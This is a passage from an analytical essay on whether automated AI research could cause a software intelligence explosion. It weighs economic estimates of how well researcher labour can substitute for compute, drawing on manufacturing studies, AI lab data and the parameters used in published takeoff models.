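where ε is the elasticity of customers' demand and χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. It is 0 if all plants use the same mix and 1 if each plant uses only capital or only labour. With σ_plant = 0.4, ε = 3 and χ = 0.1, the total is 0.66. The full calculation, which includes materials and shifts between industries, gives 0.72 for manufacturing in 1987 and 0.54 in 2007.

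It isn't clear whether an AI laboratory is more like a plant or an industry. A laboratory with one way of doing research resembles a plant, and an elasticity of 0.4 would limit its research effort to 1.6 times the current level if labour and compute have equal weights. A laboratory that can move effort between several lines of research is more like an industry. But better training data may be a poor replacement for a better architecture, whereas customers readily switch between brands of washing machine. The manufacturing figure could therefore be too high or too low for AI research.

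### The wider literature

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) found strong publication bias in 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, drawn from 121 published studies. Without a correction for this bias, the average is 0.9 when each study has the same weight, which makes Cobb–Douglas seem like a good approximation.

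Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5 and a study's data are so noisy that its estimate could easily be off by 0.7 in either direction. An estimate of −0.2 makes no economic sense, so the researchers will probably try another method. They may well publish an estimate of 1.2, because nothing about it looks wrong. If many researchers do this, the least precise studies will report the highest elasticities. Gechert and colleagues found that pattern, and estimated that a study with no sampling error would report about 0.5. Four methods based on different assumptions about this selective reporting gave estimates between 0.43 and 0.55.

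They then gave more weight to studies with better methods, which lowered the average to 0.3, with 0.6 as the upper end of the 95% interval. They accept that "best practice" is subjective, but say that to reach 0.3 it is enough to prefer studies that compare industries instead of countries and that use information about how firms respond to the cost of capital, not just wages.

The table converts these results into ceilings on research effort with fixed compute, again with equal weights.

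| Estimate | σ | ρ | Ceiling, as a multiple of today's research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, average of published estimates | 0.9 | −0.11 | 512 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected and with preferred methods | 0.3 | −2.3 | 1.3 |
| Oberfield and Raval, manufacturing in 1987 | 0.72 | −0.39 | 5.9 |
| Oberfield and Raval, manufacturing in 2007 | 0.54 | −0.85 | 2.3 |

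Correcting for publication bias makes the literature much less favourable to a software explosion, and less favourable than the number Epoch AI chose. The correction is independent of that number because Gechert and colleagues stopped collecting published studies in 2018, before Oberfield and Raval's paper appeared in a journal. The two sources differ less than they appear to in the table, because Oberfield and Raval's estimates for single plants are also between 0.3 and 0.5. Oberfield and Raval also cite two studies of public companies that used the cost of capital instead of wages and found an elasticity of 0.4.

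Economists disagree about why estimates differ. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) analysed 2,419 estimates and concluded that they differ mainly because studies model technological change differently. Gechert and colleagues found that this choice had little systematic effect. An earlier, smaller version of the US analysis, *The Elasticity of Factor Substitution Between Capital and Labor*, estimated a long-run elasticity of 0.6 to 0.7 and rejected Cobb–Douglas.

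A ceiling of 1.3 is hard to believe for AI research, because it would mean that an unlimited number of perfect researchers could speed up the work by only about a third. The lowest estimate in Forethought's five interviews was that 900 times as much labour would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. Either the interviewed researchers were much too optimistic, or the average elasticity from other industries doesn't apply unchanged to AI research.

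### Why elasticities rise with time

A factory that suddenly gains workers has to fit them around its existing machines. Later it can replace the machines, and later still someone may invent a better way to use many workers. Oberfield and Raval found the first of these adjustments when they followed individual plants over time, with an elasticity of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 once plants had fully adjusted.

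Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, explains how the long-run elasticity of substitution between capital and labour could reach 1. Forethought's argument draws on this June 2003 draft, and Jones published a later version as *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2005). Jones treats each production technique as an idea that works well at one ratio of capital to labour and badly at others. If a firm has only one technique, extra workers add little. In the long run, firms can discover techniques that suit the new ratio, so the elasticity depends on how easily they find them.

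Suppose a laboratory has 400 units of compute and knows only technique A, which needs one researcher and four units of compute for each discovery. With 100 researchers, the laboratory makes 100 discoveries a year, and hiring more researchers doesn't increase that number. Technique B needs four researchers but only one unit of compute for each discovery, and technique C needs 16 researchers and a quarter of a unit.

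| Researchers | Discoveries with A only | With A and B | With A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 25,600 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |

With technique A alone, σ is zero. Once the laboratory also knows technique B, 16 times as many researchers make four times as many discoveries, which is the Cobb–Douglas result with equal weights. Each technique still needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so the higher elasticity comes entirely from researchers switching from A to B, and it lasts only until all of them use B. After that, hiring more researchers adds no discoveries unless someone finds a technique C.

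An economist who estimated σ from this laboratory's response to prices could get almost any value. A and B cost the same when a researcher costs as much as one unit of compute. If the cost of a researcher falls from 4 units of compute to 1/4, the laboratory switches from A to B. Its ratio of compute to researchers and the relative cost of a researcher both change by a factor of 16, so the estimate of σ is 1. If the cost falls only from 1.4 units to 0.7, the laboratory makes the same switch and the estimate is 4. If it falls from 4 units to 2, the laboratory doesn't switch and the estimate is zero.

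In Jones's own model, each technique has an output per worker and an output per unit of capital, both drawn at random from Pareto distributions. In a Pareto distribution, the share of techniques above a given level falls by the same factor each time that level doubles. As the number of techniques grows, the best ones trace out a Cobb–Douglas curve. In a simulation with 300 techniques, output rose with the 0.336th power of capital, close to the theoretical value of one-third.

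Growiec (2006) showed that the result depends on the two numbers being independent. If they are related, the long-run function can be CES with an elasticity other than 1. Oberfield and Raval use a different model, in which inventors respond to the prices of labour and capital, and reach the weaker conclusion that if the short-run elasticity is below 1, the long-run elasticity lies between that value and 1. Reorganisation should therefore raise σ, but neither Jones's model nor theirs takes it above 1. Even complete adjustment would only bring σ to 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, where an explosion still requires r above 2 if the weights are equal.

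### Whether AI systems could reorganise research in days

Forethought argues that most elasticity estimates are too low for AI because they measure responses over about a year, and that fast-thinking AI systems could complete the long-run adjustment in days or weeks instead of years or decades. If so, an observer might never see the low short-run elasticity.

The first part of this argument doesn't apply well to the manufacturing figure. Local wage differences last a long time, with a correlation of 0.93 between 1990 and 2000, so the plants in Oberfield and Raval's comparison had years to adjust, and the estimate already includes switching to existing techniques. It leaves out techniques that nobody had yet invented, which matter most for AI research.

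Laboratories could adopt some labour-intensive techniques quickly. They already know how to watch experiments closely and stop failing ones early, but paying people to do this is expensive. Inventing new techniques is harder. Under the assumptions of Jones's 300-technique simulation, two-thirds of techniques suit an economy with one unit of capital per worker, but only about one in 1.5 million needs little enough capital to suit an economy with a thousandth as much per worker. Jones lets the supply of techniques grow at a fixed rate and doesn't consider the resources needed to find them.

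In AI research, finding better research methods takes compute. A new way to predict the performance of large models from tiny ones, for instance, has to be checked by training some larger models. If each check uses a thousandth of a laboratory's monthly compute, the laboratory can run 1,000 a month, and testing 1.5 million candidates would take 125 years, however fast its researchers think. If they could reject 999 out of every 1,000 candidates without a test, it would take six or seven weeks. So the speed of reorganisation depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which is the quantity in dispute. AI systems would probably adjust faster than manufacturers do, but Forethought's estimate of "days or weeks" assumes that they can do most of the searching by thought alone.

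### Outside the observed range

Forethought's objection to extrapolating from a twofold change in inputs applies especially strongly to Oberfield and Raval's estimate, because they define the elasticity as the response to a small change in prices at a given time and don't assume or derive a production function for manufacturing as a whole. The elasticity also fell from 0.72 to 0.54 in their data. About half of the fall came from customers becoming less willing to switch between products, and much of the rest came from lower elasticities within plants.

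The following calculation shows how much an undetected change could matter. All three cases start with equal weights on labour and compute, and ρ stays at −0.4 until labour has grown tenfold, so the data up to that point would be identical.

| Elasticity after the first tenfold increase in labour | Research effort after a 1,000-fold increase | After a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
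| Stays at 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Rises to 1 | 9.1 | 65 |

Extrapolation could make estimates of σ too high or too low. The elasticity might rise as laboratories discover techniques suited to abundant labour, as Jones's theory suggests, or fall once they have used up the easy ways to save compute.

### Chips and machine tools

The capital in these studies consists of buildings and equipment. When Oberfield and Raval counted only equipment, the plant elasticity was 0.45 in 1987 and 0.47 in 1992, almost the same as for all capital. But chips differ from manufacturing equipment in ways that this comparison can't test. The smaller experiments and more efficient code that Forethought describes give abundant labour more ways to save capital, which should raise σ.

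Another difference probably lowers the elasticity in AI research. In other industries, workers can often do a machine's job by hand, only more slowly. Researchers can't train a neural network by hand at any useful speed, so they can save compute only by choosing experiments more carefully, shrinking them or improving them.

AI researchers run on chips, so a laboratory with too many of them can shut some down and use their chips for experiments, whereas a factory can't turn surplus workers into machines. If the laboratory had been using half of its chips for inference, this could at most double its experimental compute. That would raise the ceiling on research effort without changing σ.

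Labour also differs between factories and AI research. Forethought's objection that such estimates leave out smarter workers is only partly right for Oberfield and Raval, who measure labour by its total pay, so a worker who earns twice as much counts as twice as much labour. This works for the range of skill in a factory, but in AI research it would treat a brilliant researcher as equivalent to several average ones and miss any gain from better experiments.

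### How much weight the estimates deserve

The estimates are most useful as evidence that labour and compute are probably not substitutes in the economists' sense (σ above 1). Only 21% of the results Gechert and colleagues collected are above 1, and publication bias has probably inflated that share. Anyone who forecasts an explosion by assuming σ is above 1 therefore needs strong evidence from AI research itself.

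Estimates from other industries are much less useful for choosing a value below 1. Most of the differences between factories and laboratories suggest a higher elasticity for AI research than for manufacturing, but nobody knows how much higher. A range from 0.5 to 1 is a reasonable starting point, with Cobb–Douglas (an elasticity of 1) as a serious possibility. Values within that range lead to very different forecasts. With equal weights on researchers and compute, an elasticity of 0.7 limits research effort to five times its current level, while 0.95 allows it to grow more than 500,000-fold. Those two values differ by only 0.25, whereas correcting for publication bias alone lowered the average estimate in the economic literature by 0.4.

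## What data from AI laboratories show

Whitfill and Wu, whose paper supplied the law of motion, also made what they call a first estimate of the elasticity for leading AI companies. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024 as the relative price of the two changed. If research needs raw compute, they estimate σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes, but if it needs near-frontier experiments, the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the Leontief case in which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

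### From spending decisions to an elasticity

The method assumes that a laboratory does its research as cheaply as possible. Let w be the cost of an employee and p the rental price of compute. The laboratory chooses its human staff, H, and its research compute, K_res, to minimise w·H + p·K_res for a given amount of research effort. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on staff adds as much research as the last dollar spent on compute, because otherwise the laboratory could save money by moving a dollar from one to the other. With a CES function, this condition becomes

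K_res / H = [γ/(1 − γ) · w/p]^σ

Taking logarithms gives a straight line whose slope is the elasticity:

ln(K_res / H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant (a firm fixed effect) so that permanent differences between companies don't affect the slope. They also assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025.

The data only roughly match the quantities in the equation. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a financial data company, and include product and operations staff as well as researchers. Training compute is Epoch AI's estimate of the total for each company's models in a given year. If a company released no major model that year, Whitfill and Wu reuse the previous year's figure. Pay comes from financial statements for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.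 The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for speed. The years they list add up to 25 observations, but their tables report 27.

Research compute is the variable with the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for it, from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year.

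### The two results

The table gives their main estimates of σ and the variations they tried, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | Observations | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
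| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The raw-compute result is more fragile than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they describe the variations as qualitatively similar. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimated elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the Cobb–Douglas value of 1. With only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

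The standard errors in the table also understate the uncertainty. They allow for correlation within each company, but this correction is unreliable with only four companies. Whitfill and Wu therefore simulated errors in their data, which roughly doubled the standard errors of the main estimates, to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for near-frontier experiments. The usual 95% intervals then run from 1.3 to 3.9 and from −0.9 to 0.7, respectively. The second interval just reaches the manufacturing elasticity that Epoch AI used.

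The two estimates differ because they measure the price of compute differently. When companies spend a growing share of their budget on an input, σ is above 1 if the input has become cheaper and below 1 if it has become more expensive, since in the second case they evidently can't easily replace it. AI companies have increased their spending on compute relative to staff. The price of a calculation fell over the period, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, because training runs grew much faster than chips became cheaper.

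For example, suppose that over two years the price of compute halves, pay stays the same, training and research compute both grow 20-fold and staff numbers grow fourfold. The growth in training compute and staff is close to what Cunningham and colleagues report for leading models and companies. The implied elasticity depends on what research is assumed to need:

| What research needs | Price after two years | Quantity per employee | Implied σ |
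|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | Half | 5 times as many | 2.3 |
| Experiments at a fixed fraction of the largest training run | 10 times as high | A quarter as many | 0.6 |
| Experiments on models of a fixed capability | A sixteenth | 40 times as many | 1.3 |

The last row assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, so that after two years an experiment on a model of the same capability takes an eighth of the compute. When Whitfill and Wu posted an earlier version online, readers pointed out that better algorithms make experiments cheaper in this way, and Whitfill and Wu agreed that their raw-compute equation would then understate the fall in the price of experiments. Correcting for this moves the estimate towards 1, because it adds the same amount to the logarithms of quantity and relative price. Accepting the readers' point, which is also the optimists' best argument,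 therefore weakens the strongest evidence for substitution.

### What the near-frontier estimate measures

The example gives 0.6 for near-frontier experiments, while Whitfill and Wu's regression gives −0.10. Some algebra that isn't in their paper shows where the difference can come from.

They define the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x · K_res / K_train

where K_train is training compute and x, which was 100 in the earlier example, is higher if researchers can learn as much from smaller experiments. Putting E in the CES function in place of research compute changes the regression to

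ln(K_res / H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln K_train

But research compute is a third of training compute by assumption, so E equals x/3 for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they have in effect assumed a constant number of experiments, and that this estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Replacing K_res with K_train/3 and rearranging gives

ln H = constant + σ · ln K_train − σ · ln(w/p)

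Research compute has dropped out of the equation, which now describes headcount. The regression has separate coefficients for training compute and relative prices, and Whitfill and Wu take σ from the price coefficient. Their estimate of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, a company's headcount was about 0.1% higher when an employee cost 1% more relative to compute. The regression's close fit, accounting for 98% of the variation in the data, is not evidence for the model because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

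The model also predicts that if σ is zero, headcount shouldn't grow with training compute, which the estimate doesn't take into account. A laboratory that needs researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, and runs the same number of experiments every year, has no reason to add researchers. Yet staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled each year between 2022 and 2024, according to Whitfill and Wu's own figures, as Cunningham and colleagues report them.

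The result changes if both coefficients must equal the same σ, as the model requires. The elasticity σ is then the growth in headcount divided by the growth in the cost of a frontier training run relative to pay, both measured in logarithms. In the two-year example, that relative cost rises tenfold, so σ is 0.23 if headcount grows by 30% a year, 0.6 if it doubles each year and 0.95 if it triples each year. These figures aren't estimates, because they use round numbers and count all staff as researchers. But they show that a model based on near-frontier experiments doesn't by itself imply an elasticity of zero.

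Noise in the data could explain some of the gap. Training compute grew while compute became cheaper, so the regression can separate their effects only by using years when one changed faster than its trend. Much of that variation comes from guesses about pay and which chips a company was renting. Random errors in a variable usually push its coefficient towards zero, and here a coefficient of zero means perfect complements.

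In the version they posted online, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the near-frontier model if they had to pick one. They reasoned that if the raw-compute model were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but doing so changed the estimate a great deal. They conceded that this reasoning is far from conclusive. It is especially weak here because their measure of research compute is training compute divided by three. Any error in training compute therefore affects both sides of the regression, so adding it could change the estimate even if the raw-compute model were correct.

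### How much compute goes to experiments

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated a very different split for the same company and year. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research figure spread over several years for accounting purposes. He assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training, so he combined the two into $5 billion for research and development. He then estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million, which leaves about 90% for experiments and other development work.

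The cost of the final runs is uncertain. You's estimate for GPT-4.5 uses ranges of 40,000–100,000 chips, 90–165 days and $1.50–3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give a cost of about $130 million, and the highest give about $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure would leave most of the $5 billion for other work.

By this estimate, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other development work as on final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed that research took a third as much as training. The two ratios differ by a factor of almost 30. OpenAI probably counts many experiments as training in its accounts, while Whitfill and Wu measured training compute from released models and then applied the accounting ratio to it. As a reader of the online version noticed, their method therefore implies that OpenAI's research compute was worth about $30 million, when the company reportedly spent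 at least $1 billion.

Whitfill and Wu replied that this kind of error doesn't affect σ if it is unrelated to relative prices. If true research compute is always 30 times their figure, for example, only the constant in the regression changes. They agreed that the discrepancy should still make people less certain of the results.

The reply is correct, but it depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which nobody has observed over time. If that ratio doubles in the two-year example instead of staying constant, the implied elasticity rises from 2.3 to 3.3 for raw compute and falls from 0.6 to 0.3 for near-frontier experiments. If the ratio halves, the elasticities are 1.3 and 0.9, and the conflict between the two models almost disappears.

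The ratio varies between companies. Denain and Wu found that final runs took a much larger share of spending at MiniMax than at OpenAI or Z.ai. Firm fixed effects remove such differences if they are permanent, but not if a company's ratio changes as it grows. Denain and Wu suggest one reason it might change. A company that is behind can learn from the leaders which ideas work, and so needs fewer experiments of its own. MiniMax's large share for final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's smaller share doesn't.

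### Trends and prices

Even with perfect data on research compute, the regression behind the raw-compute estimate would attribute the rise in compute per employee between 2014 and 2024 to the fall in compute's price. But in the same decade, researchers learned that models keep improving as they get larger, and investors paid for larger models. Both developments would have raised compute per employee even if prices had stayed the same. In a CES function, they would appear as an increase in γ, compute's weight, which the regression holds constant. If they account for half of the logarithmic rise in compute per employee in the two-year example, the implied elasticity falls from 2.3 to 1.2.

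Oberfield and Raval avoided this problem in manufacturing by comparing plants that faced different wages at the same time. The AI data allow no good equivalent. Whitfill and Wu could control for whatever all four companies had in common each year, but compute prices are similar for every company, so the remaining differences would be mostly in pay, and much of the pay data is guesswork.

Causation could also run the other way. If researchers become better at using large amounts of compute, companies will buy more compute per employee and may also bid up researchers' pay. Whitfill and Wu tried to address this by using only the variation in relative prices that follows local wages for skilled workers, which a single laboratory has little influence over. Their results barely changed. However, local wages also rose over the decade, so this method doesn't separate the effect of prices from other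 trends. The link between local wages and relative prices is also much weaker in the near-frontier model, where it falls just short of the usual threshold for a reliable instrument.

The assumption that companies minimise costs may also be wrong. Another reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18. Under Cobb–Douglas, a cost-minimising company with those returns would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute. The reader thought that Anthropic actually spent about 0.28 times as much, roughly a ninth of the predicted ratio. Whitfill and Wu answered with figures for OpenAI, which spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. With those figures, the predicted ratio is only about 3.5 times the actual one. But if most of what OpenAI calls training is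 experimentation, as You's estimate suggests, the predicted ratio is about 16 times the actual one.

The guesses about returns may be wrong, or companies may be unable to hire as many good researchers as they want. Whitfill and Wu agreed that rapid hiring has costs of its own and that large buyers of chips get discounts, either of which could bias the estimate of σ. Their model also treats all labour as alike, and they agreed with a reader that the data can't show what faster or more capable researchers would do, since companies could never buy much of either.

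### Do experiments have to grow with the frontier?

Better data would not settle which model to use, because the choice depends on how researchers learn. If a test on a small AI model remains just as informative when the best models are a thousand times larger, the relevant price is that of a calculation. If tests have to grow with the largest models, the relevant price is that of a near-frontier experiment.

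The main argument for near-frontier experiments is that small tests can miss improvements that matter mostly at large scale, such as the Transformer. Epoch AI credits the Transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, while multi-query attention, a later change that reduces the memory needed to run a model, brought no gain in training.

But the size of experiments can change. Under Whitfill and Wu's definition, x rises tenfold if a laboratory learns to extrapolate from tests a tenth as large, because the same chips then yield ten times as many useful experiments. They treat x as constant, so it doesn't affect the estimate of σ or the conditions for an explosion. If AI researchers could keep raising x, however, a fixed stock of chips could run a growing number of experiments, and even an elasticity of zero wouldn't cap research effort.

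Optimists can also cite Forethought's point that software progress didn't evidently slow as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year since 2010 in the compute used in the largest training runs, and of about 3.3-fold a year now in the world's stock of AI chips. If both rates had held for ten years, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run would have fallen by a factor of about 20.

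Under the law of motion, if σ is close to zero and experiments limit research effort, a constant number of experiments can sustain a steady rate of software improvement only if φ is 1, meaning that past progress doesn't make further percentage gains any harder. If the number of experiments falls, φ has to be above 1, which is the condition under which an explosion can happen even when the inputs are complements. A sceptic therefore can't consistently hold that near-frontier experiments have long been the bottleneck, that their number hasn't grown, that ideas get harder to find and that software progress has been steady.

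The easiest claim for sceptics to give up is that experiments have long been the bottleneck. If laboratories in 2014 had more compute than their few researchers could use, running fewer experiments would have done little harm, and hiring would have kept research effort growing. Experiments would become the limit only once researchers were plentiful, so the slowdown may still come. This would also explain the hiring, but it is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's method, which assumes that companies choose a balanced mix of researchers and compute every year.

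They can also question whether progress was steady. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach's results as efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the measured progress therefore came from larger training runs, which could have hidden a slowdown in the rest. Nobody appears to have checked whether the small-scale rate has fallen over time.

Both sides can cite a more recent case, DeepSeek-V3. Export controls had limited its developer's access to advanced chips, yet the final training run took only 2.8 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI. At $2 an hour, that is less than $6 million. This is good evidence that engineering can reduce the compute needed for a final run. It is weaker evidence that engineering can reduce the compute needed for experiments, because the figure leaves out DeepSeek's own tests and what the company learned from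 other laboratories' work.

Whitfill and Wu have not resolved the question since. In a September 2026 review, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's findings "inconclusive" and say it is unclear whether more training compute increases the need for experimental compute. They list no other estimate of substitution between labour and experimental compute in AI research.

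### An earlier estimate from computer vision

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) used published papers instead of company accounts. It analysed 136 computer-vision models, 96 for image classification and 40 for object detection. For each model, it estimated the compute used in the final training run, the skill of the team that built the model, and the model's improvement over those that researchers then used for comparison.

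Skill was the hardest to measure. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on the publication records of the teams that wrote about 49,000 machine learning papers. The network reduced each team's record to a single number, then used it to predict how often the team's paper would be cited and the prestige of the journal or conference that would publish it. On papers not used in training, this number explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as earlier citations.

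They then fitted an approximation to the CES function that is accurate when σ is near 1:

ln g = year effect + u · ln T + v · ln S + ½ρuv · (ln S − ln T)²

Here g is the improvement, T is training compute, S is skill, and u and v are the returns to compute and skill. With Cobb–Douglas, ρ is zero and the squared term disappears. If the inputs are complements, ρ is negative, so teams with a lot of compute and little skill, or the reverse, improve on earlier models by less than Cobb–Douglas predicts.

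Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated σ on 10,000 random resamples of the data. They report that the estimates cluster very tightly around 1, and slightly above it for the tasks with the most data. They show this only in a graph and give no interval. The returns to each input imply that a cost-minimising team would spend between 29% and 44% of its budget on compute. That is well below the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill assume for AI companies, and a lower weight on compute makes an explosion easier under Cobb–Douglas.

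This design has advantages over the company data. It compares papers from the same year, so a field-wide trend can't produce the result. Compute varies by more than four orders of magnitude, far more than capital per worker in most economic studies. The measure of labour also includes ability, which Whitfill and Wu had to ignore.

However, the tight clustering is weaker evidence than it appears. Errors in measuring skill or compute tend to shrink the squared term towards zero, which pushes the estimate of σ towards 1 whatever its true value. The sample may also make skill and compute look more substitutable than they are. Weak teams with little compute rarely produce publishable results, so the papers that used little compute probably came mostly from strong teams.

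The larger difficulty is that the study measures a different kind of substitution, namely how far a skilled team can match a less skilled team's results with a smaller final training run. Besiroglu and colleagues had no data on the earlier trial runs and didn't know whether larger projects used proportionally more of them. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no new chips would have to do without those trial runs.

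## The values that published takeoff models use

Most models of an AI takeoff leave out the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments. Many contain a parameter called σ, usually set between 0.5 and 0.7, but it tends to describe how well one task can replace another. Using such a value to judge whether labour can replace experimental compute can give the wrong answer.

Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023), the oldest model compared here, includes experiments. It divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, which AI systems gradually take over. Two reports he co-wrote in 2025 use a simpler model and start from the point at which AI systems do all the research. One, written with Daniel Eth for Forethought, is about whether automated research would cause a software explosion. The other, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson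 and Houlden 2025), estimates how far and how fast one would go.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) covers the whole economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the model that Kokotajlo and Lifland used to replace their April forecast. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies several research sectors that make one another more productive, while Tadepalli models AI research alone. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do.

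| Model | Inputs and functional form | σ and its stated basis | Compute for experiments | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's framework (2023) | Human and AI labour across research tasks (CES), plus compute | 0.67 between tasks, from studies of capital and labour | A separate input | AGI in 2040 with his original settings |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI labour only, in Jones's equation | None | Fixed, and discussed as a separate obstacle | An explosion is plausible |
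| Davidson and Houlden | AI labour only, in Jones's equation | None | Not a separate factor | 60% chance of more than three years' progress in one year |
| *GATE* | Human and AI labour across all the economy's tasks (CES), plus capital | 0.61 between tasks (range 0.17–0.83), from studies of capital and labour | Not separate from spending on research | Investment in compute may exceed 10% of world GDP |
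| AI Futures model | Coding labour and compute (CES), multiplied by research taste | 0.33 between coding tasks, a default that users can change | A separate input, which limits the gains from coding | 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding, with Lifland's settings |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Research in a network of sectors, in a growth model like Jones's | None in the headline condition | Funding for research grows with the economy | A singularity within six years in a simple simulation |
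| Tadepalli | Human and AI labour across research tasks (CES) | 0.61 between tasks (range 0–0.83), mainly from GATE | Left out | Conditions for an explosion hold in 49% of random draws |

The results in the last column aren't directly comparable, because the models treat compute differently. Only Tadepalli and the two reports from 2025 hold the stock of chips fixed. The AI Futures model lets a company's compute grow during the takeoff, and GATE lets the whole world build more chips.

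### One letter for several elasticities

Whitfill and Wu use σ for substitution between cognitive labour and research compute, as in the rest of the argument about a software explosion. In Tadepalli's model, σ describes how well progress on one research task makes up for a lack of progress on another. It also determines how well AI labour can replace human labour in research as a whole, because AI systems do some of the tasks and people do the rest. On any single task that AI systems can do, AI and human labour are perfect substitutes. GATE's σ describes substitution between all the tasks that workers do in the economy.

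Tadepalli writes that nobody has estimated the σ in his model. He therefore borrows 0.61 from GATE and notes that other models of AI-driven growth use similar values. Davidson chose 0.67, and Korinek and Suh chose 0.5 in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). All three values draw on economy-wide studies of how firms replace labour with capital, though they are now applied to research tasks. Because they share this origin, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

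Applying GATE's σ of 0.61 to labour and experiments, with equal weights on the two, implies that research on a fixed stock of chips can never go faster than three times today's pace, and that no r is high enough for an explosion if φ is below 1. Yet Tadepalli's model produces an explosion at its central values, which include a σ of 0.61.

Both models have a ceiling, but in Tadepalli's it rises as AI systems learn to do more tasks. If AI systems can do a share α of the tasks and their labour is unlimited, research effort reaches

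H / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where H is the number of human researchers. The formula is easiest to understand when σ is 0, so that the scarcest task sets the pace. If AI systems do nine tenths of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth and do ten times as much of each, so research goes ten times as fast. With σ at 0.61, abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the scarce human work, and the maximum is about 370 times the pace of people working alone. It rises to about 130,000 times once AI systems do 99% of the tasks.

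AI systems can take over tasks from people, but this doesn't give a laboratory more chips. An elasticity of 0.61 between tasks therefore allows an explosion, while the same elasticity between labour and experiments rules one out unless better software also makes experiments more informative or reduces the compute they need.

A finding that σ hardly matters can mislead in the same way. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* is an interactive model of how much AI speeds up researchers, and its σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. The model assumes researchers produce eight times as much code as before. If coding and other work are complements, researchers spend less time on coding once it gets easier, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than eight times as productive to reach that output. But the extra code is also worth less to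 them, and the two effects nearly cancel.

The next table compares METR's case with an eightfold increase in labour on fixed compute. It gives labour and compute equal weights. It also assumes that coding took half of the researchers' time before AI, which reproduces METR's central figure of 2.83.

| σ | Speed-up for researchers who produce 8 times as much code | Research effort with 8 times as much labour and fixed compute |
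|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

METR's result depends on having observed the amount of code. In the last column, only the increase in labour is known, so nothing offsets the effect of a lower σ. The gap between the rows also widens as labour grows.

### Models with no elasticity

Eth and Davidson's Forethought report on a software explosion sets research effort equal to AI labour, which gives compute a weight of zero in the CES formula. They discuss the fixed supply of experiments separately. Their main finding, that the feedback from AI research probably outweighs diminishing returns, does not account for this limit.

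They also assume that training a model and running a trained one become more efficient at the same rate. Their evidence suggested that training efficiency doubled about every eight months and running efficiency about every four, and they settled on six months for both. If the separate figures are right, the number of AI researchers would grow 64-fold in two years, while the number of experiments on models of a given capability, which depends mostly on training efficiency, would grow eightfold.

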